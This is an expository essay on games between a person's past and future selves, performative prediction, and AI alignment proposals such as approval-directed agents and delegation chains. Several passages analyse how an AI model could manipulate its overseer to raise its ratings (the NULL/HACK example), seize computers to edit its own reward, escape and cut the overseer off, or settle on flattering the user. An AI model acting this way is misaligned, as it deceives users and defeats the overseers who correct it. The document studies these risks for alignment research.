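So far, each self has been able to answer the other again. Suppose instead that there is only one April and one October, and that October Nora sees April Nora's report before giving her own. We can then solve the game by *backward induction*, the method consistent Nora used to decide when to eat her cheese.

In the game of treats, October Nora names whichever treat April Nora didn't, so the assistant saves the money whatever April Nora says. In the savings game with no limits and no cost, if April Nora reports $x$, October Nora reports $12-x$ and always gets the average of 6 she wants. This game had no equilibrium when the selves could keep revising their reports. With a form that runs from 0 to 10, April Nora can protect herself by reporting 0, since October Nora can then raise the average only to 5.

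When the cost is a quarter, April Nora knows that if she reports $x$, October Nora will report $9-\tfrac{x}{2}$, which offsets half of any exaggeration. April Nora therefore exaggerates less and reports 2.8. October Nora then reports 7.6, and the assistant saves 5.2.

| Savings game | April's report | October's report | Saved | April's loss | October's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
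| Form from 0 to 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of lying, neither sees the other's report | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of lying, October sees April's report | 2.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 1.80 | 1.28 |

October Nora gains from speaking last. April Nora also does better than she would if neither saw the other's report, because both selves spend less on lying. Showing a later self what an earlier one said can therefore reduce that waste, even though it gives the later self an advantage.

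Backward induction requires a last self who sees the earlier reports and still has something at stake in her answer. For evaluations to cycle, the selves need some reason to keep answering each other, such as returning every year or being free to revise their answers. Cycling can happen even in a single round if neither self sees the other's answer and each tries to predict it. April Nora expects October Nora to say "restaurants", so she plans to say it too, then realises that October Nora will foresee this and say "concerts", and so on without end.

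### Several equilibria when there is no last self

Suppose the savings game, with a cost of ¼, repeats every year with no final year, and neither self sees the other's report until the year is over. One equilibrium is for the selves to report 2 and 8 every year, losing 2 each. But they can also be honest every year and lose only 1 each, on the understanding that if either ever exaggerates, they will report 2 and 8 from then on. If April Nora breaks this arrangement, her best report is 3, which cuts her loss that year from 1 to 0.5. She then loses an extra 1 in every later year. If she multiplies losses by a factor $\delta$ for each year of delay, she does at least as well by staying honest whenever $\delta$ is at least ⅓.

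If the selves knew which year was the last, honest reporting would no longer be an equilibrium. In that year neither self has later years to protect, so they report 2 and 8. The threat therefore can't deter them in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Many equilibria can exist even without threats. Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, study an infinite sequence of selves with Laibson's discount factors $\beta$ and $\delta$. They excluded threats by letting each self's saving depend only on her current wealth, and still found infinitely many equilibria.

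In these equilibria, the savings rule looks like a staircase, where all levels of wealth on the same step lead to the same saving. Suppose Nora has just enough wealth to reach a step, and the rule has her save just enough for tomorrow's self to reach the next one. If she saves a little more, tomorrow's self spends the extra, but if she saves a little less, tomorrow's self and every self after her fall a whole step behind. Tomorrow's self would not mind this, because the steps are spaced to make her indifferent between moving up and staying put. Today's Nora would mind, because she gives the day after tomorrow more weight relative to tomorrow than tomorrow's self will. So she saves exactly enough, and following the staircase is best for her because she expects later selves to follow it too.

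Many staircases work this way, and they lead to different levels of wealth. Under Krusell and Smith's condition, if $\beta=0.9$ and $\delta=0.95$, any level of wealth can be a resting point when the interest rate is fixed between about 5.8% and 17%. In the standard model, where $\beta=1$, this happens only at one rate, about 5.3%. In the summary of another version of their paper, Krusell and Smith conclude that two identical people in identical situations might make different decisions. They add that the question has a well-defined answer when the horizon is finite.

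A later paper, *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cao and Werning, 2018), makes this a little less alarming. It gives conditions under which the direction of saving is the same in every equilibrium where saving depends only on wealth. The person either saves at every level of wealth or runs her wealth down at every level, depending only on whether the interest rate is above a threshold set by her impatience. So an assistant might be able to predict that Nora's selves will end up saving, but not how much.

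Having several equilibria can also keep a computer from finding any of them. Maliar and Maliar report in *Ruling Out Multiplicity of Smooth Equilibria in Dynamic Games* that numerical methods fail to converge even on a simple version of this savings problem with a known exact solution. They trace the failure to a continuum of smooth solutions to the equation that the methods try to solve, and propose extra conditions that single one out. So an assistant's calculation of what the selves will do may never settle even if they have an equilibrium. A savings form without limits needs a limit or a cost before an equilibrium can exist, whereas a game with many equilibria needs a way to choose among them.

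### How often does play settle?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many choices, has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. His theorem covers any evaluation form with a fixed list of answers, but not one that accepts any number. It also doesn't show how players can reach an equilibrium. Nash's proof starts from a rule by which players adjust their strategies, but Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this rule can cycle.

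In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) generated two-player games with random payoffs and counted how many had cycles. Cycles become more common as the players have more choices and as their interests conflict more. With ten choices each and a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs, only 2.7% of games had no cycle. The researchers then ran six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 choices per player, starting each game from 100 different points. The share of cycles among a game's possible end points accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. The rules sometimes failed even in games with no cycle.

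A game can have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium, and which one the players reach may depend on who moves first. In one of Pangallo and colleagues' examples, the same starting point leads into a cycle if one player moves first and straight to an equilibrium if the other does.

Heinrich and colleagues compared players who take turns in a fixed order with players whose turns come at random. They found that as games with more than two players get larger, the share in which fixed turns lead to a pure equilibrium falls towards zero. With random turns, the share rises towards 100% of the games that have one. Players easily get stuck in a cycle when the order is fixed, while a random order eventually takes them out of it. With two players, the order doesn't affect the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium. If each has $m$ choices and $m$ is large, that chance is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$, or 18% for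 a scale with 100 points.

The calendar fixes the order in which a person's selves take turns. If Nora's assistant asked for ratings every season, it could break the regular pattern by skipping some seasons at random. This resembles best response with inertia, a rule from game theory in which each player, with some probability, keeps her current choice instead of responding.

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, show that this rule eventually leads players to a pure equilibrium in nearly all games that have one, have no ties, and have many players compared with the number of choices. This is because best responses in such games can lead from any combination of choices that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Chance may decide which one the players reach, and the result doesn't establish how long it takes.

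The same researchers later studied games with many choices and few players in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026). They report that as the number of choices grows, about 98.7% of three-player games with a pure equilibrium have this property, as do more than 99.99% of such games with four players, but the share falls to zero with two players. Their example of a game with many choices is AI models debating each other in ordinary language, and a person who writes free-text feedback has just as many choices. Nora would be in the worst position if she had two selves, though her evaluations might still settle. The paper cites a finding that in nearly all such two-player games, a path to a pure equilibrium exists from every starting point if the players accept any improvement instead of insisting on the best one.

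I would not treat any of these percentages as a forecast for a real person. The payoffs in a random game have no structure, whereas Nora's selves share a bank account and a body and agree about a great deal. Given Pangallo and colleagues' results, that agreement should make cycles rarer. Developers also choose reward rules deliberately. Almost no random games with many players have a potential, but the savings game has one whatever the two ideals are, because the assistant takes an average and the losses are squared.

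### Could a better learning rule always find an equilibrium?

A cleverer way of learning might help the selves when best responses fail, but only within limits. In the 2000s, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied rules under which each player knows only her own preferences and everyone's last choices. They showed that for any such rule, there is a game with a pure equilibrium that the players may never reach.

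*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) removes the restriction on what players know. It allows any rule that moves the players smoothly and without randomness from their current strategies to the next, and leaves them where they are once they reach an equilibrium. To count as convergent, a rule must steadily reduce some measure of how far the players still have to go, and this measure must be the same at all equilibria that are connected to one another. The paper proves that for some games no rule meets these conditions.

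The example is a two-player game with three choices for each player, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole but the space of all possible strategies does not, so a rule that drew every starting point steadily onto the loop would have to do something like shrinking a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible.

The example depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs would break them. In a game without such ties, a convergent rule always exists, because the rule can simply move straight to a chosen equilibrium. This is of little use, since someone must already have found that equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Players who move at random will eventually come close to an equilibrium, but this may take exponentially long.

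The problem remains even if we only ask for an approximate equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues found a range of games, not only ones with exact ties, in which no rule converges even to an approximate equilibrium. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), showed this for approximations that leave a player up to about 0.09 short of her best-response payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result also assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium.

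Ties are harder to dismiss as coincidences in a game of evaluations than in an ordinary game, because an assistant will often carry out the same plan whether Nora gives it three stars or four, and then all her selves are indifferent between the two ratings. But a loop of equilibria requires more than a few ties, so it is unclear how often the theorem would apply to a real system.

For games without ties, the obstacle seems to be computation. Biggar and colleagues show this for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium. If a computer could quickly work out which way the rule moves from any given point, that direction would define a line with an equilibrium on it, and there is a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. The computer could then quickly find an equilibrium of any game, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Biggar and colleagues conjecture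 that every rule guaranteed to converge is just as hard to compute, but they give reasons to think that the usual methods of proof won't settle the question. The difficulty arises when there are many selves or very many possible reports. With two selves and a ten-point scale, an assistant could instantly check all 100 pairs of ratings for a pure equilibrium.

One can also study where play goes over time instead of requiring an equilibrium, as *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* does. The mathematician Charles Conley proved in 1978 that any process of this kind ends up among states to which it can keep returning with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. In the game of concerts and restaurants, the four pairs of answers form such a set. A developer could treat the whole cycle as the outcome and have the assistant spend the cycle's average, €50 a month. Average spending would be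 the same if both selves chose their answers by tossing coins.

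## What changes when the AI predicts evaluations not yet given?

In the savings game, the assistant acted on reports it already had. When it plans Nora's year in January, it acts on a prediction of her December rating, and the plan then affects that rating. Acting on a prediction can therefore make it come true or turn out false.

### Who revises last

There are good reasons to allow retroactive rewards, which people set or revise after the action. If Nora praises a practice plan in January and finds in March that it has hurt her wrist, she should be able to lower the rating so the assistant learns not to repeat the plan.

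But an assistant that expects revisions has a reason to consider later ratings as well as the first. Say it is choosing between two plans. January Nora would give the first plan 9 and the second 4, while December Nora would give them 3 and 7. If December Nora replaces the January rating with probability $q$, the first plan has an expected final reward of $9-6q$ and the second $4+3q$. The assistant prefers the first plan only if $q$ is below 5/9. If $q$ is 80%, the plans are worth 4.2 and 6.4, so it chooses the second, even though January Nora prefers the first.

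With more selves, let $q_t$ be the probability that self $t$ enters a rating that replaces all earlier ones, independently of what the others do. The weight of her rating in the expected reward is then

$$w_t=q_t\prod_{s>t}(1-q_s).$$

If a later self is certain to revise the evaluation, the evaluations of the selves before her get no weight. An assistant that is sure December Nora will have the final say therefore tries to satisfy only her.

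The last person able to revise an evaluation could be Nora, a thief with her password, or the AI itself. In an online discussion of how developers train models, one participant argued that quick ratings don't remove this problem. Even if people rate each action within ten minutes, they may go back and lower the reward whenever they discover a mistake. Training then favours models whose actions score well after all edits, however late, and a model that could seize the computers and raise its own reward might do so.

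Another participant objected that such a model might come to value what people had been rewarding, such as not hurting anyone, rather than the recorded number. The first replied that a model that cared about long-run reward, or about anything that follows from it, would behave just as well in training. Both kinds of model would get the same rewards until one of them had a chance to change the record, so developers can't tell from the rewards alone which kind they have trained.

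### An agent guided by predicted approval

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* recounts that Paul Christiano made predicted approval one of the foundations of his work on AI alignment in the 2010s. His proposal, *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to give an actual rating.

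This limits Arthur to moves that it predicts Hugh will like, whereas an ideal chess program would play a winning move even if Hugh could not see why it was good.

Arthur's choice also depends on what Hugh knows when he rates. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to the other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should judge the risk as it looked beforehand, or give a very bad rating for a collapse and only a small penalty for caution. For example, if staying put always earned 0.995, Arthur would stay.

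In the version closest to Nora's assistant, Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from examples. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any past time, including actions Arthur didn't take. Christiano noted that a clever enough Arthur would realise that its rating for today's action is whatever Hugh later enters. He still expected Arthur not to try to manipulate Hugh, unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward. But he was less comfortable with this version than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

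In an online discussion, a critic doubted the contrast with AIXI. If some argument would brainwash Hugh into giving high ratings, the critic asked, wouldn't Arthur show it to him, just as an AIXI that looked only one step ahead would?

Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating either because Hugh likes it or because it changes how he rates. One-step AIXI accounts for both effects, while Arthur considers only the first. Suppose action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, AIXI compares 0.7 with 0.6 and chooses X. Arthur chooses Y, because Hugh rates Y higher than X with or without the increase.

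The harder case is an action that reverses Hugh's ranking. Christiano called the two options NULL, which leaves Hugh alone, and HACK, which alters him. Some illustrative ratings show how Arthur would choose between them.

| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Hugh | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered Hugh | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One-step AIXI compares the unaltered Hugh's rating of NULL with the altered Hugh's rating of HACK. The two ratings are equal here, but if the altered Hugh rated HACK 0.95, AIXI would choose HACK.

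Arthur first estimates the probability $p$ that it will choose HACK, because that determines which Hugh will be entering the ratings. The expected ratings are

$$\text{NULL: } 0.9(1-p)+0.1p=0.9-0.8p,$$
$$\text{HACK: } 0.1(1-p)+0.9p=0.1+0.8p.$$

HACK has the higher expected rating only if $p$ is above 50%. If Arthur starts with $p$ at 40%, it expects 0.58 for NULL and 0.42 for HACK, so it leaves Hugh alone. Once it takes that choice into account, $p$ falls to zero and NULL looks even better. If it starts with $p$ at 60%, the figures are reversed, so it chooses HACK and $p$ rises to 100%. Either way, Arthur's initial expectation leads it to the choice that confirms it. At exactly 50% Arthur is indifferent, but the slightest change in its estimate sends $p$ to zero or 100%.

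The formula in Christiano's comment swaps the two probabilities, multiplying the unaltered Hugh's ratings by the probability of a hack. With these ratings, Arthur would choose HACK only when $p$ was below 50%, and neither expectation would be self-confirming. The error looks like a slip, because Christiano's written conclusion, that Arthur hacks only if it thinks hacking is likely enough, fits the corrected formula.

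More generally, if the unaltered Hugh prefers NULL by $d$ and the altered Hugh prefers HACK by $a$, the tipping point is

$$p^*=\frac{d}{d+a}.$$

Stronger disapproval of HACK from the unaltered Hugh raises the tipping point, but on a scale from 0 to 1, that disapproval, $d$, can't exceed 1. If the alteration makes Hugh give HACK 1 and NULL 0, even his strongest disapproval beforehand can't raise the tipping point above 50%.

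The outcome then depends on where Arthur's first estimate comes from. Christiano thought that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine that estimate. A long history of leaving Hugh alone would presumably keep it low, but that history is weak evidence about a kind of opportunity Arthur has never had.

Christiano conceded that retroactive ratings make this worse. Arthur might predict that its later self will escape and enter ratings that favour escaping, and Arthur might act on those predicted ratings now. Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent this, because the rating for today's step may arrive after many later steps. The critic added that a single action could cut Hugh's connection immediately and then seize the terminal, however long that took.

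For protection, Christiano relied more on making each action too small to contain a whole attack, and on having Hugh rate an action as if it had not happened, which is a form of decoupled feedback. MONA, a recent training method, likewise optimises single actions for a person's judgement of whether they are good in general. Filan (2025) discusses it with one of its developers in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*.

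### Retraining on data the model has changed

Statisticians face the same circularity when they use predictions to make decisions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. They give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Developers who retrain a model on recent data may be training it on the effects of its own earlier predictions.

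Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people use the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

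A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that it would itself produce.

One of their examples can be adapted to forecasts of whether Nora will enjoy her practice. Without any forecast, she enjoys 60% of her morning sessions and 40% of her evening ones. But she is suggestible. Her real chance of enjoying a session rises 1 point for every 5 points the assistant's forecast is above 50%, and falls 1 point for every 5 points it is below. The first forecast for mornings is 60%, which raises the real figure to 62%. After retraining, the forecast is 62%, which raises the real figure to 62.4%. With further retraining, both converge on 62.5%, the stable forecast.

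If the assistant minimises its squared error, the optimal forecast is 66.7%. Nora enjoys only 63.3% of her mornings under that forecast, so it is over 3 points too high. Its average loss is still slightly lower than the stable forecast's, 0.2333 instead of 0.2344, because it makes her more predictable. The stable forecast matches how often she enjoys her mornings once it has influenced her, while the optimal one gives up some accuracy to influence her more.

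Arthur and one-step AIXI differ in the same way. NULL and HACK are both stable for Arthur, because the Hugh that results from each action judges that action to be the better choice. One-step AIXI looks for the optimal point, and it counts an action's effect on Hugh in that action's favour.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

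Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when it is large, the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best one. $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the condition makes retraining a contraction, just as the cost of lying does in the savings game. For Nora's forecasts, each round multiplies the distance by a fifth.

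If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose Nora hates being predictable, so she skips practice whenever the forecast gives her at least a 50% chance of practising, and practises otherwise. If the assistant forecasts 100%, she skips. It then retrains and forecasts 0%, so she practises. The forecast alternates forever, and no single forecast is stable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the same three assumptions for the theorem and notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge unless all three hold.

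Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound guarantees that the models are close only if $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the *highest* loss. This can happen when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, a range in which retraining is sure to reach that model.

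For example, let $\theta$ describe Nora's evenings, from −1 (all quiet) to 1 (all parties), and let her taste $z$ settle at $0.6\theta$. The assistant's loss is $\theta^2/2-z\theta$, so its best plan for a fixed taste is $\theta=z$. If it starts with all parties, her taste settles at 0.6, so it next plans $\theta=0.6$. Her taste then settles at 0.36, and the plans continue towards 0. But once her taste settles, a plan of 0 gives a loss of 0, while all parties or all quiet evenings give a lower loss of −0.1.

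The assistant shouldn't necessarily aim for the optimal point instead. Extreme plans score better here because they give Nora strong tastes that are easy to satisfy. The system in Carroll and colleagues' example gained in a similar way by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. "Optimal" in this literature means the lowest loss by the standards of the people the model produces, and Nora might not want to become one of them.

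### When no single model is stable

When the convergence condition fails, even finding a stable model may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that this task becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game almost as soon as $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1.

Randomising helps, as it did in the game about concerts and restaurants. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use *no-regret* learning methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If developers keep every model such a method produces and pick one at random each time, the mixture becomes stable in the long run, however people respond to it. For the contrary Nora, the assistant could forecast 50% on half the evenings and 49% on the others, and she would practise only on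 the 49% evenings. No fixed forecast would have lowered the average loss on those same evenings by more than about 0.005, so the mixture is almost stable, although the forecasts are of no use to her.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that developers can turn a stable mixture into a single stable model when the original convergence conditions hold. They can therefore look for mixtures without giving up the simpler solution where it exists.

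An assistant that acts over time raises further problems because its choices affect which situations come next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the two definitions to this case. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the rewards and circumstances it brings about, and optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is judged under the rewards and circumstances it brings about itself.

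Their example of the difference has two actions, which could be practice and dinner with friends. If Nora practises on a share $\theta$ of evenings, she rates practice at $0.5-0.2\theta$ and dinner at $0.5+0.2\theta$. When she practises on a quarter of evenings, practice gets 0.45 and dinner 0.55, for an average of 0.525. But an assistant that retrains on those ratings drops practice altogether, because dinner scores higher. Without practice to make the dinners better, the dinner rating falls to 0.5. The practice rating rises to 0.5, so neither action scores higher and the policy is stable.

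Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the developer adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. However, the penalty their theorem requires can be very large. With a single situation, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards that shift by at most 0.01 per unit of change in behaviour, the formula requires a penalty weight above 2,400. An assistant with two possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1 would then choose each action almost exactly half the time, whatever the rewards were. The theorem covers the worst case, so a smaller penalty may often be enough, but it doesn't establish how small.

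Randomising over policies doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is *locally* stable if the assistant couldn't gain by acting differently in the situations it already meets, weighted by how often it meets them. It is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better, including policies that lead to situations the assistant now rarely meets. Mandal proves that a suitable learning method always approaches local stability, but gives an example in which no mixture comes close to global stability. An assistant that never lets Nora get past the first dull month of cello lessons could be locally stable without being globally stable.

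*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for reaching stable policies that may be worse than the optimal one, and offers a method that aims for the optimum. This method would suit the practice example, where Nora's enjoyment rises and falls but her standards stay the same. If the policy can change her standards, the same method would look for a policy that changes them in whatever way leads her to give the highest ratings.

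### When the user's taste moves with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this second possibility directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round of their setup, a user picks one of several outputs from a generative model, using a rule that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two outputs. Developers train the next model on the selections, and the user's taste drifts towards the new model's average output.

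In a simple example, an assistant suggests concerts 55% of the time and dinners 45%, and Nora's taste starts at 0.1 on a scale from −1 (dinners) to 1 (concerts). Her score for a concert equals her taste, and her score for a dinner is the negative of her taste. In each round she picks between two random suggestions, the next assistant suggests concerts and dinners in the proportions she picked them, and her taste moves halfway towards the new mix. After eight rounds, more than 95% of the suggestions are concerts. If her taste had started at −0.1 and the assistant had suggested dinners 55% of the time, she would have ended up with dinners instead.

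Wei and colleagues prove that if training uses only the users' selections, every option has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that option and the user's taste matches it. Unless another option looks identical to the user, the model and the user's taste will converge to that equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it. Nora's final ratings would then show that she is content with her concerts, but not that a small difference at the start could have made her equally content with dinners.

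If developers mix in enough data from a fixed source, however, the system has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. In Nora's case, both the suggestions and her taste return to the middle if half of the training data comes from an equal mix of concerts and dinners. But at the same sharpness of choice, the general proof's bound on the model's own update guarantees convergence only if her picks make up less than about 0.7% of the data.

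Someone still has to choose the fixed source. Wei and colleagues offer an algorithm for choosing the source and its share so that the equilibrium keeps a desired level of diversity at low cost. But Nora's taste would settle somewhere else with a different source, so the developer partly decides what she will come to like.

Similar loops already occur in the training of language models. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how developers collect comparisons of the current model's answers and periodically replace the reference model that limits how far training can move the model. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, then for certain training objectives the ideal result doesn't depend on which answers they compared. This assumes that people's scores stay the same while the model changes, and Wei and colleagues drop that assumption.

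### What a trial-and-error learner can converge to

An assistant may also learn by trying actions and recording the rewards, without modelling its effect on anyone. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study such learners in environments that respond to their policy as well as to each action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's careful driving looks better in a trial where other drivers don't know what to expect, but once they know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

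Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action, has accurate estimates in the long run and settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*. Every action a ratifiable policy takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. When there is only one situation, this is the same condition as performative stability. A ratifiable policy is a kind of equilibrium, and Bell and colleagues prove that one exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. Mandal and colleagues had written that this model doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium, because the environment's response is random.

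A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts which boxes a player will choose and fills them accordingly. The same rewards could describe an assistant that can be frank with Nora or flatter her. Let $p$ be the share of the time it is frank, and suppose that she knows $p$ and trusts the assistant accordingly. She rewards a frank answer with $10p$ and a flattering one with $5+10p$. Flattery earns 5 more whatever $p$ is, so always flattering her is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5. An assistant that was always frank would earn 10, but this kind of learner can't settle on that policy.

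There can also be several ratifiable policies. With Hugh's ratings, there are three: never hacking, always hacking, and hacking half the time.

Sometimes the only ratifiable policy is one the learner can't follow. In the puzzle *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the man will choose. Only a fair coin toss is ratifiable. Christiano's formula, as printed, would put Arthur in the same position. A learner that takes the action it currently rates highest, except for occasional experiments, never chooses with even odds, so it can't converge. A *softmax* learner, which chooses higher-rated actions more often and gradually becomes less random, can do better. In simulations of an uneven version of the puzzle, softmax learners reliably found the right odds if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

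Slowness doesn't always help a learner settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues construct a Repellor Problem with three actions, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. Near that policy, actions that the learner chooses slightly more often also earn more, so the learner drifts away from it. Further out, each action's reward depends on how often the learner chooses the next action in a cycle, so no other policy is ratifiable. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles in this problem.

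Even the learner's long-run averages may not settle. In another game from Bell and colleagues, the learner plays rock–paper–scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner does, and a loss lowers the reward ten times as much as a win raises it. In five simulated runs, a learner that mostly played the move it currently rated highest kept switching between the three moves and stayed with each for longer and longer, as players do in Shapley's game. Bell and colleagues believe that its averages never converge, but have not proved it.

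## Can a chain of future selves define the objective?

An assistant that tries to earn high ratings from Nora later has a reason to change her into someone who rates it highly. But Nora has good reason to give her later selves a say, since they will know how her plans turned out and will have had longer to think. One proposal tries to use their judgement without letting the assistant choose which future self judges it. Nora picks a near-future self she trusts, that self picks the next, and the last self in this *delegation chain* judges what the assistant should do today.

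### From an imaginary thinker to people who might exist

The proposal is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, in which developers give an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible results, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

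The short summary *Formalizing value extrapolation* starts from an emulation, a computer copy of one person's mind. In a hypothetical environment, the copy has extremely powerful computers and all the time she needs. Whatever values she finally decides on become the AI's values. The AI would only have to reason about what she would probably decide, without running the copy.

Readers found several weak points. The copy would have to build her surroundings from nothing, so a small choice at the start could change everything she decided afterwards. Christiano himself noted that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change her view of whether hypothetical people matter. The AI might also influence her choice of values. If she tries to predict how it would act on each set of values she could choose, it might behave in whatever way leads her to choose values that are easy to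 satisfy. One reader replied that the copy should neither take input from the AI nor simulate it.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) replaced the imaginary copy with people who might really live in the futures an AI is considering. The report, written for the Alignment Research Center, is mainly about getting honest answers from an AI that predicts the future better than people can. For example, a camera may show a diamond safely in its vault after someone has tampered with it, and an AI that predicted the picture correctly probably had to take the tampering into account. An appendix covers what people could do if they solved this problem for plain questions.

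Nora could then ask factual questions about any predicted future, such as "Will I have eaten?" or "Is the woman on the camera really me?", and get true answers. Asking "Is this future good?" would be much less useful, because a sound answer may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The delegation chain is a way to use the first kind of question to answer the second.

### How the chain works

In the simplest version, where the assistant can predict the result of each action with certainty, the procedure has four steps.

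1. The assistant considers many possible futures. Most contain people who could judge on Nora's behalf, such as Nora tomorrow if it locks the front door tonight and Nora tomorrow if it doesn't. She asks what happens to each of them and picks the one whose decisions she trusts most, $H_1$.
2. The assistant predicts whom $H_1$ would pick from the same futures. This is $H_2$.
3. It predicts whom $H_2$ would pick, and so on for a long time.
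4. It predicts how much the last delegate, $H_N$, would like each action it could take today, and takes the one she would like best.

If $f(h)$ is the person whom $h$ would most like to judge next, then

$$H_{n+1}=f(H_n),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a U_{H_N}(a).$$

Nora only has to compare two versions of tomorrow's self, not work out where the chain leads. She might, for example, prefer the one who had dinner to the one who missed it. She will usually delegate to a later version of herself, but she can choose someone wiser or someone who will outlive her. If she picks a single delegate from a huge number of candidates, the one who looks most trustworthy may be unusually likely to judge badly, so Christiano and colleagues also let her spread her trust over several.

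The proposal needs four assumptions. The AI must be able to keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources and keeps their options open. People must accept a future in which AI takes care of the basics and otherwise mostly waits for them to decide what is good. The AI must understand what people want and what they will say, at least well enough to follow the reasoning in the report. The people in the chain must also be basically reasonable and able to follow that reasoning.

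Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could send the chain off course. They trust it anyway, mainly because people already rely on such a chain. What Nora does today affects who she will be tomorrow, and her hope of reaching wise conclusions in old age depends on each self passing the job to the next. She can be as cautious about this with an AI as without one. If her later selves can't work out what is good, even with all the tools they will have built, nobody else is likely to do it for her.

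The comparison leaves out the fact that, in the chain, a prediction of Nora's judgement at 60 affects what the assistant does while she is 30, when she can't yet check whether the prediction or the judgement is any good. In ordinary life, she uses her judgement at 60 to decide what she does at that age.

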